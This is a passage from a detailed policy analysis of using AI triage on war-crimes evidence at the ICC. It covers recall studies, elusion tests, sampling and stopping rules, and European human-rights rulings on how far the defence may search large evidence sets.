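In the technology-assisted reviews, people read an average of only 1.9% of the documents. The difference in recall was less consistent than the averages suggest. Manual review had slightly lower recall on one request and higher recall on two others. Almost the whole gap came from the remaining two, on which the manual reviewers found only 25% and 37% of the relevant documents. Manual review was therefore more inconsistent than uniformly poor, which is also worrying because an office wouldn't know which kind of result it had.

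There are reasons to discount the comparison a little. The manual reviewers were law students and professional document reviewers, whose decisions served as a first draft of the answer key. The teams using technology could appeal those decisions to a senior lawyer, and had an obvious motive to do so when it would improve their score. Cormack also belonged to one of the two successful teams. The study shows that the best technology of 2009 could beat ordinary manual review, but it can't show that any particular tool will do so today or on material in Acholi.

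Later work mostly agrees. In *Navigating Imprecision in Relevance Assessments on the Road to Total Recall* (2017), Cormack and Grossman used 401,960 emails that one state archivist had classified alone as part of his job. More than two years later, he judged a sample again without seeing his earlier decisions. Cormack and Grossman estimated that with technology-assisted review he would have achieved the same recall and better precision while reading far fewer emails. The human reviewers' wrong rejections in the opioid test fit the same pattern.

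A second reader can catch most of what a single reader misses. *Single-Reviewer Abstract Screening Missed 13 Percent of Relevant Studies* (Gartlehner and colleagues, 2020) reports a randomised experiment in which people decided whether summaries of medical research met set criteria. A single reviewer missed about 13% of the relevant summaries and a pair missed about 3%, close to the 2% expected if the two made their mistakes independently. The summaries were short and in a language the reviewers could read, so this is probably near the best that full review could achieve. The result also supports reading everything twice, the most expensive part of the earlier estimate.

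These findings apply only partly to criminal evidence. Relevance in a civil case is often a matter of degree, and much of the disagreement between reviewers probably concerns documents that don't matter much. Few reviewers would overlook an explicit order to burn a village if it was in a language they knew. Exonerating evidence is seldom that explicit. A wedding video might support an alibi, but until someone mentions the alibi, a reviewer could reasonably mark the video irrelevant, and a second reviewer would probably do the same.

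So full review would have to be repeated whenever the case changed, at nearly €6 million each time, while software can search the collection again for a new name or date at little cost. Only what the reviewers wrote down lasts from the first review. Noting the people, place, language and likely date of each video takes more than a minute, but someone could then find the wedding later even if the automatic transcript was useless. If reviewers only ticked "irrelevant", their review may make matters worse, because staff will assume that a colleague has already checked the file.

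### Rare things are easy to overlook

People are also more likely to miss something when it seldom appears. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner tested this in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), in which volunteers looked for tools among other objects. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only one picture in a hundred did. People who almost never find anything tend to stop looking sooner and to expect to find nothing.

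The laboratory setup may explain part of this effect. In *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, Fleck and Mitroff (2007) let volunteers change the answer they had just given, and most of the effect disappeared. The volunteers had apparently been pressing the "no" key out of habit and noticing their mistake too late. An evidence reviewer can go back to the previous file, so this cause of error should matter less.

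But the effect also appears in professional work. For *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (2013), Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe slipped mammograms that showed cancer into the normal workload of a screening clinic, where cancer is rare. Radiologists missed 30% of them, compared with 12% of the same cancers in a test where half the cases were positive. Exonerating items in a large evidence set are probably much rarer than one in a hundred. The laboratory figures may not hold for items that rare, or for video with sound instead of still pictures, but there is no reason to expect the problem to go away.

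*The Invisible Gorilla Strikes Again* (Drew, Võ and Wolfe, 2013) weakens the argument that wide reading reveals the unexpected. In the experiment, 24 radiologists searched lung scans for small growths, the last of which had a picture of a gorilla added to it. Twenty did not report the gorilla, although eye tracking showed that 12 of them had looked straight at it. Reviewers with a strict list of things to find may likewise look at an alibi without noticing it. An office that wants reviewers to notice the unexpected has to give them a looser task and more time, and will probably get less consistent results on the listed items.

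Taylor describes a police force that had already solved its case when it ran the data through Cellebrite's software, which found a chat message identifying the suspect that investigators had not seen. He doesn't say whether anyone had tried to read everything first, and a vendor will naturally pick a flattering example. It is still quite believable that investigators who had all the phone's data missed the message.

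Human review is still useful where the software is weak. In the earlier illustration, the software passed on only 15% of the relevant recordings with poor sound or an unfamiliar dialect. Suppose a listener who knows the language misses three relevant recordings in ten. That listener would find 70 of 100 such recordings if given them all, but only about ten if given just the 15 that the software passed on. People and software also tend to miss different items, so an office gains most by using people where the software performs worst.

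### Full review of smaller sets

A narrower rule would require people to review everything in defined parts of the evidence set and allow AI triage for the rest. Whether this works depends heavily on how the office draws the boundary. A boundary based on custody, such as "every file on this phone", comes from a seizure record and doesn't depend on software. A boundary based on content, such as "everything about the attack", requires a person or software to decide what each file is about, which brings back the problem that full review was meant to solve.

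A suspect's phone is therefore the best candidate for full review. Suppose it holds 40,000 messages and 10,000 photographs that take five seconds each to review, and 300 recordings that take two minutes each. One person could review all of it in about 80 hours, or two working weeks. A second reader would double the hours, and translation would add more. The phone may show where the suspect was and what he knew, and it keeps ambiguous messages in context. The defence is also generally entitled to inspect the phone under Rule 77, so the prosecution should want to know what is on it.

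Reading a whole phone intrudes on the privacy of the suspect's family and friends, and the phone may contain messages to a lawyer. Someone outside the investigation would need to remove those first. Other devices may hold far too much data to read. Abshire mentioned a case with more than 20 terabytes, which no one could read in two weeks.

Witness statements are another good candidate, because they are few and important. Reading 40 pages for each of a hundred witnesses, at two minutes a page, would take about 133 hours. Staff will read the formal statements anyway, but the Office would still have to search for each witness by name to find informal ones, such as an interview with an activist.

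Watching all the footage from one place and day would give investigators a much fuller picture of an attack. If there were 600 clips of three minutes each, one person could watch them all twice in 60 hours. But investigators would have to select the clips by date and location, which are often missing or wrong. The office could also include undated files from the same sources, which would make the set larger but address the most obvious omission.

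The choice of place also matters, because a set limited to the town where the killings happened leaves out the wedding in the next town. An office could define one set covering the crime and another covering the suspect's possible movements that day. The second is harder to define before the suspect has given an account, but the Prosecutor's duty to investigate both sides equally is a good reason to try. Otherwise, full review of chosen subsets could become a thorough search for evidence of guilt alone.

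A less obvious set to review in full is the files that the software could not process, including locked archives, recordings without a transcript and anything in a language the tools don't support. If these made up 2% of the 4.3 million items, reviewing all 86,000 at five minutes each would take 4.5 person-years and cost about €580,000, under 1% of the OTP's 2025 budget. This is probably the best value of any full review, because no software has made a usable judgement about these files. The set won't include recordings for which the software produced a confident but meaningless transcript, because the software will log those as successes.

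## How can investigators check the material nobody has read?

Investigators can read a random sample of the items the software did not select for review to estimate how much relevant material they are missing. About 3,000 items give a usable estimate even for a collection of millions. But a sample that size would almost certainly miss a particular alibi video, so a good result doesn't rule out important evidence among the unread items. Other methods improve the odds of finding such a video, but mostly when investigators guess correctly what it looks like or where it is.

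### The elusion test

The elusion rate is the share of the unselected set that is relevant after all. Lawyers in civil cases estimate it with an elusion test, which has three practical steps:

1. The office settles its selection criteria and cut-off, which fixes the unselected set.
2. Staff draw a random sample from the unselected set, so that every item has the same chance of inclusion.
3. People review each sampled item without seeing the software's score or label.

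The rest is arithmetic:

- Elusion rate = relevant items in the sample ÷ items in the sample
- Missed items = elusion rate × items in the unselected set
- Recall = relevant items found ÷ (relevant items found + missed items)

Suppose software selects 300,000 of 4.3 million items, and reviewers find 120,000 of those relevant. A random sample of 3,000 from the other 4 million contains six relevant items. The elusion rate is 6 ÷ 3,000, or 0.2%, which suggests that the software missed about 8,000 relevant items. Recall is 120,000 ÷ 128,000, or about 94%. At two minutes an item, reading the sample takes 100 hours.

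This estimate depends on only six items, and another random sample might easily have contained three or ten. The 95% confidence interval, a range calculated to contain the true value in at least 95% of such tests, runs from about 2,900 to 17,400 missed items. Recall is therefore between roughly 87% and 98%.

The software may have missed relevant items even if a sample of the unselected set contains none. If 0.1% of the set were relevant, a sample of 3,000 would contain no relevant items about 5% of the time. The rule of three, a statistical shortcut, puts the upper limit on the relevant share at three divided by the sample size. Here that limit is 0.1%, so the 4 million unselected items could include about 4,000 relevant ones.

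Reviewing more of the selected set can't replace this sample. *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari, 2026) proves that labels from selected items alone can't establish a useful limit on how many relevant items the software missed. Reviewers would see the same selected items whether none or all of the other 4 million were relevant.

Recall can also be poor when the elusion rate is low. If reviewers had found only 2,000 relevant items in the selected set, the same 0.2% would mean that the software had missed 8,000 of 10,000 relevant items, for a recall of 20%. An office could truthfully report that 99.8% of its unread material was irrelevant, but that figure alone would hide the poor recall.

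Some American civil courts already order these tests. In January 2023, one ordered a company called Deal Genius to sample the documents its search terms had not matched, according to a decision published by FindLaw. The OTP uses a review program made by Relativity, which includes an elusion test in the edition that customers run on their own servers. Relativity's *Project Validation and Elusion Testing* describes one version of the test that samples only the discarded items and another that samples the whole project and also estimates recall.

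### Getting an honest answer from the sample

Reviewers who know that the software rejected an item may be inclined to reject it too. *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (Grossman and Cormack, 2021) compares them to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was picking up cues from people who knew the answer. It argues that if reviewers can guess how a document was coded earlier, there is no limit to how wrong the recall estimate may be. An office can avoid this by mixing the sampled rejects with items the software selected in one queue. *Unbiased Validation of Technology-Assisted Review for eDiscovery* (Cormack, Grossman and colleagues, 2024) describes a practical way to compare software-assisted review with exhaustive manual review without letting the sample bias the result.

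For recordings, the reviewer also has to listen to the original, because the software may have missed the item due to a bad machine transcript. The test therefore takes longer than the 100 hours above and costs more.

Even reviewers who work blind make mistakes. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari allow for this by dividing the upper limit on missed items by the lowest share of relevant items that reviewers can be trusted to recognise. If that share is 70%, the upper limit in the example rises from 17,400 to about 24,900, and the lower end of the recall interval falls from 87% to 83%. An office could also have three experts judge each item and take the majority view, which is feasible for the 3,000 sampled items but not for all 4 million. Grossman and Cormack suggest that this might achieve about 75% recall and precision against another expert's judgements, compared with 65% for one expert.

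The test also has to cover every point at which an item can drop out. In the example, reviewers rejected 180,000 of the selected items. If 5% of those were relevant, the investigation has lost another 9,000 items and recall is about 88% rather than 94%. The law firm Sidley, summarising the Deal Genius decision, defines the set to sample as the documents that no search term matched plus those that reviewers rejected. ACEDS, a trade association for e-discovery specialists, warns that reviewing an elusion sample alone can overestimate recall. For war-crimes evidence, the sampled set should also include files that would not open or that a date filter removed.

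Sample sizes in civil cases often follow a convention, and Sidley gives a typical range of 1,000 to 2,400 documents. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) traces an "odd fixation" on the number 2,399 to the sample needed to estimate elusion within two percentage points at 95% confidence. In a set of 4 million items, two percentage points is 80,000 items. The uncertainty is much smaller when relevant items are rare, so an office should calculate it from the sample result instead of quoting the standard two points.

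The opioid test shows how wide the intervals can be. The expert's sample of 1,000 documents contained 73 relevant ones, and Cormack and Grossman give an interval of 52.3% to 75.3% for the team's recall and 77.9% to 94.2% for the language model's. If only 1% of the documents had been relevant, the sample would have contained about ten relevant ones, and the intervals would have been far wider. Grossman and Cormack doubt that anyone can estimate recall precisely within a single case. They accept that such samples may reveal a major failure but say the samples cannot guarantee success.

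An office that finds a failure and fixes it needs a new sample to test the fix. Suppose four of the six missed items are recordings in Acholi, and staff improve the Acholi search until it finds them. Testing the new search on the old sample would make it look better than it is, because staff designed it with those items in mind. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari make it a condition of the whole method that labels used to design a search are not also used to certify it.

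### One item among four million

The chance that a sample of 3,000 includes one particular item out of 4 million is 3,000 ÷ 4,000,000, or 0.075%. The table shows how this changes if the unselected set contains more exonerating items. The last column assumes two minutes per item and the same 1,600-hour working year as the estimate for full review.

| Exonerating items in the unselected set | Chance that a sample of 3,000 contains at least one | Sample needed for a 95% chance | Person-years to read it |
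|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.075% | 3,800,000 | 79 |
| 10 | 0.75% | 1,035,000 | 22 |
| 100 | 7.2% | 118,000 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 53% | 12,000 | 0.25 |

Even the sample of 118,000 would contain only about three of the 100 items on average. Finding them would show that the software was missing exonerating evidence, but the other 97 or so would remain unread.

A cleverer way of choosing what to read can't remove this limit. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari prove a minimum for how many items any method must read, on average, to reliably rule out a given number of missed items without assuming anything about where they are. Suppose an office wants to show that fewer than 100 relevant items remain among the 4 million. It accepts a 5% risk of a false assurance and wants the test to succeed at least 95% of the time when the software has missed nothing. Even if the office used what it had already read to choose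 each new item, it would have to read at least 36,000 unselected items on average when the software has missed nothing.

Software can have high overall recall and still miss most of the exonerating evidence, because there is so little of it. Suppose the 128,000 relevant items in the example include 400 exonerating ones, and the software found 100 of them. Recall for exonerating evidence is only 25%, but finding the other 300 would raise overall recall by about a quarter of a percentage point. The sample of 3,000 would probably contain none of the 300.

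Sampling therefore measures how well the selection process works. It can't establish that the unselected set contains nothing that would clear the suspect.

Some e-discovery specialists think the fear of missing one crucial document is exaggerated. Roitblat (2020), in *Is there something I'm missing?*, used software to identify the topics in documents that a review had found and in those it had missed. Every topic in the missed documents also appeared in the found ones. *FOMO* (2021) makes the same case and adds that highly probative documents are not systematically harder to find. It compares searching for them to paying to look for a lottery ticket that may be worth nothing.

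This argument works well for a company's emails, where dozens of people may discuss the same decision, but less well for an alibi. *FOMO* itself finds signs that topics follow something like Zipf's law, with a few very common and many rare. The only video of a wedding would be among the rare ones, and software that detects topics from words that recur across documents may not recognise something that appears once. The lottery comparison also assumes that whoever pays for the search bears the loss if it stops too soon, but in a criminal case the prosecution pays and the defendant may go to prison. *FOMO* accepts that the missed documents could contain a new fact and claims only that this is unlikely.

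### Sampling by language, source and file type

If investigators know where the software is weak, they can sample more heavily there. Suppose the 4 million unselected items include 400,000 recordings in languages that the transcription tool handles badly, and the elusion rate among those recordings is 1.5%, or 6,000 missed items. The other 3.6 million items contain the remaining 2,000 missed items, a rate of about 0.06%. If reviewers found 4,000 relevant recordings in the badly handled languages, recall is 40% for those languages and 98% for everything else, although overall recall is still 94%.

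An ordinary sample of 3,000 would include only about 300 of these recordings. A stratified sample, which sets a separate quota for each group, could take 1,500 from each. Staff then estimate the total number missed by multiplying each group's elusion rate by its size and adding the results.

*Algorithm Validation as a Policy Audit* (2026) used this design to check a language model's assessments of documents that software had redacted for race-blind charging decisions. People reviewed 103 of the 4,879 documents, with short ones sampled at more than five times the rate of long ones. The researchers then corrected for the unequal rates, because the oversampled short documents would otherwise have distorted the total.

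If investigators divide a sample among too many groups, each part will be too small to show much about its group. To show with 95% confidence that a group's elusion rate (the share of its unread items that are relevant) is at most 1%, reviewers must check 299 randomly chosen items and find nothing relevant. To make that claim about ten groups at once with the same overall confidence, they must check 528 items from each, because every added group is another chance to be wrong. Even an elusion rate of 1% would mean missing 4,000 relevant recordings in a group of 400,000.

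Investigators also have to group files in ways that match the software's weaknesses. Grouping by language can fail because the labels usually come from software, which may have labelled an Acholi recording as English before transcribing it as nonsense. Grouping by source is safer where the office recorded who supplied each file. It also helps in the search for exonerating evidence, because a suspect's relatives are more likely than a victims' group to have filmed the suspect at a wedding. Grouping files doesn't make a single video much easier to find, however. Even if the office knew the video was among 40,000 files from one town, a sample of 3,000 would miss it more than nine times out of ten.

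### A search written for the defence

An office can also search the whole evidence set a second time, using criteria for evidence of innocence instead of guilt. Someone outside the investigation team could list what the defence might argue, such as that the suspect was elsewhere, that another unit did the killing, that the suspect had no control over the killers, or that a witness had reason to lie. They would then work out what material would exist if each argument were true.

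To find evidence of an alibi, it may be most useful to search for the suspect's face, voice, car or phone anywhere except the scene of the killings, within a day or two of them. Investigators wouldn't have to guess beforehand that the suspect was at a wedding, for example. For the argument about control, they could search for messages in which subordinates ignore the suspect's orders, or in which the suspect tries to punish them for abuses. A language model could apply these criteria, but people would still have to open whatever it flags.

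Sample reviewers should apply the same criteria. If they record whether each of the 3,000 items might help the defence as well as whether it is relevant, the test also produces a rough elusion rate for exonerating material with almost no extra work. Finding even one such item would be a serious warning. The sample would often contain none, but under the rule of three the unread material could still hold up to 4,000.

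The search can find only what its author thought to look for, in a form the software can read. Early in an investigation, there may be no suspect to search for. The author may also believe the suspect is guilty and put less effort into the defence's arguments, so it helps to choose someone who did not build the case.

### Planting items with known answers

Investigators can also hide items already known to be relevant in the collection and count how many the software selects. If it selects 17 out of 20, estimated recall is 85%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 62% to 97%. If it selects all 20, they can say with 95% confidence that recall is at least 86%. To show recall of at least 95% with the same confidence, they would need about 59 items with no misses.

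These figures are valid only if the planted items are a random sample of the relevant ones, and exonerating items are too rare to collect that way. Repke, Tinsdeall and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Stop Me Now, `Cause I'm Having a Good Time Screening*, tested a version of this method on research papers. The method needed 15 known relevant papers for a recall target of 80%, and finding those at random would have required reading about 300 papers on average. If one item in 10,000 were exonerating, finding 15 would require reading about 150,000 items.

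An office would have to choose the items by hand, from closed cases or from exonerating evidence that staff had already found. Since someone managed to find most of these items, they are probably easier to find than the ones still missing. The test can reveal a failure but can't establish a recall rate. If the software ranks five out of six known alibi videos near the bottom, the office has found a serious failure with very little work. It should run the test on a copy of the collection, since adding test items to the evidence store would be hard to explain in court.

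Planted items can also show what kinds of damage cause the software to miss relevant material. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari describe altering relevant items, for example by paraphrasing them, varying the spelling or adding scanning errors, then counting how often the software fails to select the altered versions. For war-crimes evidence, staff could add gunfire or radio static to a clear recording and find how much makes the system miss it. The results would cover only the kinds of damage staff tested.

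### A second model

If two models search the same material independently, investigators can use the overlap between their results to estimate how much relevant material both missed. Biologists estimate animal populations in a similar way, by marking some animals, releasing them and seeing how many marked ones turn up in the next catch.

Suppose the first model finds 1,000 relevant items and the second finds 800, after people have removed the wrong ones, and 720 items are on both lists. The first model found 720 of the second's 800, or 90%. If it also found 90% of all relevant items, its 1,000 items imply a total of about 1,111. The formula is:

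Estimated total = (found by first × found by second) ÷ found by both = (1,000 × 800) ÷ 720 ≈ 1,111

The models found 1,000 + 800 − 720 = 1,080 different items, so together they missed an estimated 31. Their combined recall would be about 97%.

The calculation depends on the models making their mistakes independently, and they probably won't. If both read the same machine transcripts, neither will find a recording that the transcription software turned into nonsense. Suppose there are 200 such recordings. The two lists and the overlap stay the same, so the estimate is still 1,111, but the true total is 1,311 and combined recall is 82%. If instead one model is good at text and the other at images, the overlap is small and the estimate comes out too high.

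A second model is most useful if it works from different inputs, for instance directly from the audio. A person who listens to a sample of recordings provides an even more independent check. Companies often train their models on similar data, so a second model from another supplier may make the same mistakes as the first.

*Using Chao's Estimator as a Stopping Criterion for Technology-Assisted Review* (2024) uses a more elaborate estimate of this kind to decide when reviewers can stop. The method performed well in simulations, and a cautious version that used the 95% confidence interval matched the recall of earlier methods with less reading. The simulations don't show how well it would work on recordings that no model can process accurately.

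The second model also has to be accurate enough to be a useful check. *LLM4SCREENLIT* (2025) reports tests in which language models screened papers for research reviews. In 46 of 54 sets of classifications, the models missed more than half of the relevant papers. The share missed ranged from 14% to 100%, and no model did well on all three collections. Newer models may do better, but a good result on one collection is weak evidence of how a model will do on another. An office would need to test the second model on the office's own material before relying on its agreement with the first.

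### When to stop reading

Many reviewers using technology-assisted review stop after a long run of irrelevant items. Repke and colleagues tested 15 stopping methods in 223 simulated reviews, using 81 collections that people had already screened in full. The table gives some of their results.

| Stopping method | Recall target | Average recall reached | Runs that missed the target |
|---|---|---|---|
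| Fixed number of irrelevant items in a row | None | 34% | Not applicable |
| Point at which new finds level off | None | 90% | Not applicable |
| Estimate from the model's own scores | 95% | 24% | 91% |
| Estimate from a curve fitted to the finds so far | 95% | 84% | 23% |
| Known relevant items hidden in the queue | 95% | 100% | 0% |
| CMH, a statistical test | 95% | 100% | 0% |

A stretch of irrelevant items is a poor reason to stop reviewing, because relevant items tend to turn up in clusters. The model runs out of one kind of relevant item, brings up nothing relevant for a while, and then starts bringing up another kind. In a war-crimes case, reviewers might finish the messages about a checkpoint and stop just before the first voice notes. Stopping when finds level off gave good recall on average, but in the worst tenth of runs it found 36% or less of the relevant items.

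CMH was the only method that never stopped a review before it reached its target, at any target level the researchers tried. It calculates how likely the results so far would be if the review had not yet reached the target, and stops only when they would be improbable. With a 95% target, reviewers who had already reached it read, on average, another 34% of the remaining items before CMH stopped the review. At that rate, if reviewers of the 4.3 million items reached the target after 1 million, they would read about 1.1 million more, although CMH tended to waste less effort on larger collections.

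One of the researchers helped to invent CMH, but the team published its code and tested many rival methods. The bigger problem is that the test collections differ from a large evidence set. They averaged 3,600 records, of which about 5% were relevant, and the researchers left out any collection with less than 1% relevant records. An evidence set of 4.3 million items is more than a thousand times larger, and exonerating items are far rarer in it than relevant records were in the test.

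Some reviewers combine several rules for when to stop reading. In *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection* (2026), a research review, screeners had to find every key paper they already knew about, read at least 10% of the 15,808 records and at least twice the estimated number of relevant ones, and then see 50 irrelevant records in a row. They stopped after 1,693 records, having found 381 relevant ones. But their initial random sample of 158 records had contained eight relevant ones, which implies about 800 in total. Because that estimate rests on only eight records, the true number could plausibly be anywhere from about 350 to 1,540. The screeners met all four conditions, but they may have found nearly all the relevant records or only about a quarter of them.

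*Decision-Theoretic Stopping Rules for Document Screening* (2026) points out that current stopping rules count relevant documents but ignore what each one contains. *Confidence-Based Stopping Methods for Systematic Reviews* (2026) proposes stopping once there is enough evidence for the decision it is meant to inform, since further reading may not change the answer. This makes sense for a medical question on which many studies agree, but it could be dangerous for a prosecutor, because there may be enough evidence to charge someone long before anyone reaches an item that would clear them. An office could use such a rule to stop collecting further proof of guilt, but it would need a separate rule for when to stop searching for evidence that helps the defence.

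An office should record whatever rule it uses, and the result, before the defence and the judges ask for them. Researchers often fail to do this. *Artificial Intelligence and Automation in Evidence Synthesis* examined 96 research reviews in which software had excluded records without a person reading them, and 57 did not state when the screening stopped or why.

### When the case changes

An elusion test measures recall for one definition of relevance. If the prosecution adds a charge, names another suspect or receives notice of an alibi, the definition changes and the old result no longer applies. The six relevant items in the sample of 3,000 were relevant under the old definition, and a wedding video among the other 2,994 would have counted as a correct exclusion even if it might now support the alibi.

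The office then has to search the whole evidence set again, including everything that earlier searches did not return, and test the new search on a fresh sample. At 100 hours per sample, ten such tests would take less than one person-year. The office should also recheck items that reviewers rejected under the old definition.

Better software is another reason to search again. If a new model transcribes Acholi much more accurately, running it on the old recordings may make some of them searchable for the first time. New files are also a reason, since a test from January doesn't cover the hundreds of thousands that arrive by December.

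A new search depends on someone noticing that the case has changed. A formal alibi notice is hard to miss, but if a witness mentions in passing that the suspect's cousin got married that week, investigators may not think to search for the wedding. The office could ask interviewers to log every new name, place and date, and search the whole evidence set for them each month.

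## What must the defence and the judges be able to see?

The defence needs the items the prosecution selected, a way to have the whole evidence set searched by criteria it chooses, and a record of how the software made the selection. European human-rights judges have accepted that defence lawyers need not be able to read everything. But their reasoning depends on lawyers being able to find the important items by searching, and a search can miss recordings that were badly transcribed.

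### Why the defence is a second check

An accused person knows things that investigators can only guess at. If the prosecution says he directed a killing, he can tell his lawyer that he was at a cousin's wedding that afternoon, who filmed it, and what his family calls him. The lawyer can then search for those names. The lawyer also has much more reason to keep looking after the first search fails than a prosecutor with a convincing case.

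This check has limits. The defence usually arrives years after the sorting began, and it looks only for what helps its client. It may also not want to explain its theory to the prosecution to get a search done. Before there is a suspect, the Court's independent Office of Public Counsel for the Defence could fill part of the gap. It already has the task of protecting defence rights early in an investigation, and it could comment on the selection criteria before staff apply them.

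How much the defence can check depends on its access.

| What the defence can use | What it could find | What it would still miss |
|---|---|---|
| Items the prosecution disclosed | Wrong translations, forgeries, missing context | Anything the prosecution left out |
| A list of the other items, with dates and sources | Gaps in the collection, and particular files to request | Important files with ordinary-looking entries |
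| Searches that someone else runs for it | Files matching its names, places and dates | Files without usable text, and leads it would have noticed itself |
| Direct search of the whole evidence set | The same files, plus leads from one file to the next | Files the software can't read, unless someone opens them |
| A complete copy | Whatever its own staff and tools can find | Whatever it has no time or money to look for |

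The third level probably brings the biggest improvement, because the defence can then use what the accused knows to search the unselected items for an alibi. A complete copy is of limited use because one person would need decades to look even briefly at every item.

### The Icelandic bankers

There appears to be no public ICC ruling on how much of an AI-sorted evidence set the defence may search. The nearest guidance comes from the European Court of Human Rights, which applies the right to a fair trial in Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights. Its judgments don't bind the ICC, but ICC judges often consult them, and Article 21(3) of the Rome Statute requires the ICC to apply its law consistently with internationally recognised human rights.

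The European Court of Human Rights' *Sigurður Einarsson and Others v. Iceland* (2019) concerned four businessmen convicted over a share deal at the bank Kaupþing shortly before it collapsed in 2008. Investigators had seized a vast amount of data and narrowed it down in stages:

1. They kept everything they had seized as the "full collection of data".
2. They ran three keyword searches in an e-discovery program called Clearwell, which put 775,802 documents into folders.
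3. They searched and read within those folders, and marked the documents connected to the case as "investigation documents".
4. They submitted some of these to the court as evidence.

The defence regularly received copies of the investigation documents and a list of those the prosecution had not submitted. In January 2013 the prosecutor refused access to the full collection and the Clearwell folders, except for the defendants' own emails and recordings of their tapped calls. In March the defence asked for a summary of the documents in the folders, or at least of those that matched 15 search terms. The trial court refused because Icelandic law didn't require the police to create new documents for the defence.

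Iceland's Supreme Court also rejected the complaint about access. It noted that the data included details of many bank customers' private affairs, and held that the defendants had been invited to examine the collections on police premises. That second point is hard to reconcile with the prosecutor's refusal in January 2013.

The Strasbourg judges considered that the prosecution had no advantage over the defence with the full collection, because the prosecution didn't know what was in it. But the prosecution had created the Clearwell folders without involving the defence and without a judge's supervision, so the judges considered that the defence should, in principle, have been able to search those folders for exonerating evidence.

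The judges nevertheless found no violation on this point, by six votes to one, according to a notice from the Finnish bar association (Asianajajaliitto, *EIT*, 2019). They relied heavily on the fact that the defendants had not asked a court for access to the full collection or for a new search with their own keywords, and had not specified what they were looking for. This seems strict, since the defence had asked for a summary based on 15 search terms, though not for a search as such. Judge Pavli, the one dissenter, disagreed with both the majority's general approach and its specific findings (*Partly Dissenting Opinion of Judge Pavli*, 2019). The trial still breached Article 6 for a separate reason, because a Supreme Court judge's son had worked for the bank.

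### The manager with 14 million files

Seven weeks later, the European Court of Human Rights decided *Rook v. Germany* (2019), the case of a senior manager at an electronics retailer whom a German court had convicted of taking bribes. Police had recorded about 44,970 phone calls and put transcripts of 28 in the case file. They had also seized some 14 million electronic files and selected about 1,100 of them.

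Rook's lawyer could listen to the calls at the police station for up to four hours a day, with an officer present. For the early visits, he told the police in advance what he wanted to search for, and they copied the matching files to a laptop. The courts refused to give him his own copy because the recordings included other people's private conversations. He made about 22 visits. Even if he had used all four hours each time and each call lasted only three minutes, he could have heard about 4% of the calls.

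The electronic files raised a different problem, because the police had loaded them into a forensic program and the copy the lawyer received in May 2012 could be read only with software costing €4,031.72. The trial court refused to pay, pointing out that Rook could afford three lawyers. In September, three and a half months before the verdict, the police supplied a version that free software could open. Spending ten seconds on each file would have taken one person 24 years of full-time work.

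The Strasbourg judges held that it was enough, in principle, for the lawyer to have "an effective opportunity" to analyse the data and pick out what he considered relevant, even without time to hear every call and read every message. He could narrow the calls by phone line and time, and the police gave him lists to work from. The judges unanimously found no violation for either the calls or the electronic files, according to a press release published by BayRVR (2019), a Bavarian legal journal.

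In the same judgment, the European Court of Human Rights also held that authorities' duty to disclose material evidence in their possession covers potentially relevant items they have never considered. This goes further than the narrow reading of the ICC Prosecutor's duty, which would exclude files that nobody has opened. States may still ask the defence to give reasons for a request, and may withhold evidence where strictly necessary, provided that the court's procedures make up for the disadvantage to the defence.

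In September 2023 the Grand Chamber of the European Court of Human Rights ruled for the accused in *Yüksel Yalçınkaya v. Türkiye*. Turkish courts had convicted a teacher of belonging to a terrorist organisation, mainly because intelligence data indicated that he had used a messaging app called ByLock. They had not given him the raw data or properly addressed his request for an independent examination of it. The judges held that access to the reports in the case file didn't remove his interest in seeing the data behind them. Because the prosecution relied on this data, the ruling supports checking an incriminating machine result more strongly than it supports searching unread material.

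### How well does this reasoning fit AI triage?

In *Sigurður Einarsson*, the finding about the full collection rested on the idea that both sides were equally ignorant of its contents. AI triage changes this because once software has transcribed, translated and indexed 4.3 million items, prosecutors can search nearly all of them within minutes of hearing a new name, even if they have read very few. A defence team without the same index is at a clear disadvantage. An evidence set processed this way is therefore more like the Clearwell folders, which the defence should in principle have been able to search.

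*Rook* fits less well because phone calls have reliable dates and numbers. A video may have the wrong date, no known location and a transcript full of nonsense, so the lawyer could run every sensible search and still miss it. An "effective opportunity" would then have to include another way to find material, such as a list of files by source or a person who can listen to the recordings that the software handled badly.

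Most of the defendants in these cases also knew much of the material. Rook took part in conversations that the police recorded, and three of the four Icelandic defendants held senior posts at the bank or its Luxembourg subsidiary. But a commander on trial for what his troops did has probably never seen most of the videos of it. He is better placed when the issue is an alibi, because he knows where he says he was.

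The Icelandic case also suggests that defence lawyers should make specific requests early and take any refusal to a judge. They can do this only if they know that software selected material and roughly how it did so, and the prosecution may not have told them.

### What lawyers and judges at the ICC have proposed

The working group of the ICC Bar Association (ICCBA) wanted the selection algorithms disclosed. It also wanted the Registry to help give the defence and victims' lawyers equal access to tools and forensic expertise. Equal access to tools may matter more in practice than disclosure of the algorithms. A language model's inner workings are billions of numbers, and a lawyer could learn almost nothing from them about why the model missed a wedding video. The lawyer would learn far more from the instructions staff gave the model and the results of their tests.

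The working group also considers algorithms whose reasoning people can't follow ("black boxes") incompatible with judicial accountability. Taken literally, this would rule out most modern transcription and translation software. A better test for triage might be whether outsiders can measure what a tool misses, which doesn't require understanding how it works.

McIntyre and Vialle argue that undisclosed training data and opaque processing undermine equality of arms, the principle that neither side should have to argue its case at a substantial disadvantage. They also warn that software that learns from prosecutors may come to favour evidence of guilt without anyone noticing. The defence therefore needs to know whether the tool learns from its users and, if so, whose decisions it learns from.

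Shankar worries that people who send information to the Court may stuff it with legal keywords or leave out parts of their story if they don't know how software will treat it. She draws on research about Airbnb hosts, some of whom wrongly listed their homes as safe for children because they thought the algorithm preferred this. She acknowledges that nobody has yet tested whether OTPLink users behave similarly. But publishing the exact criteria might make things worse, since anyone who wanted to plant false evidence would know which words to use. This is a good reason to give the full criteria to the defence and the judges but only a summary to the public.

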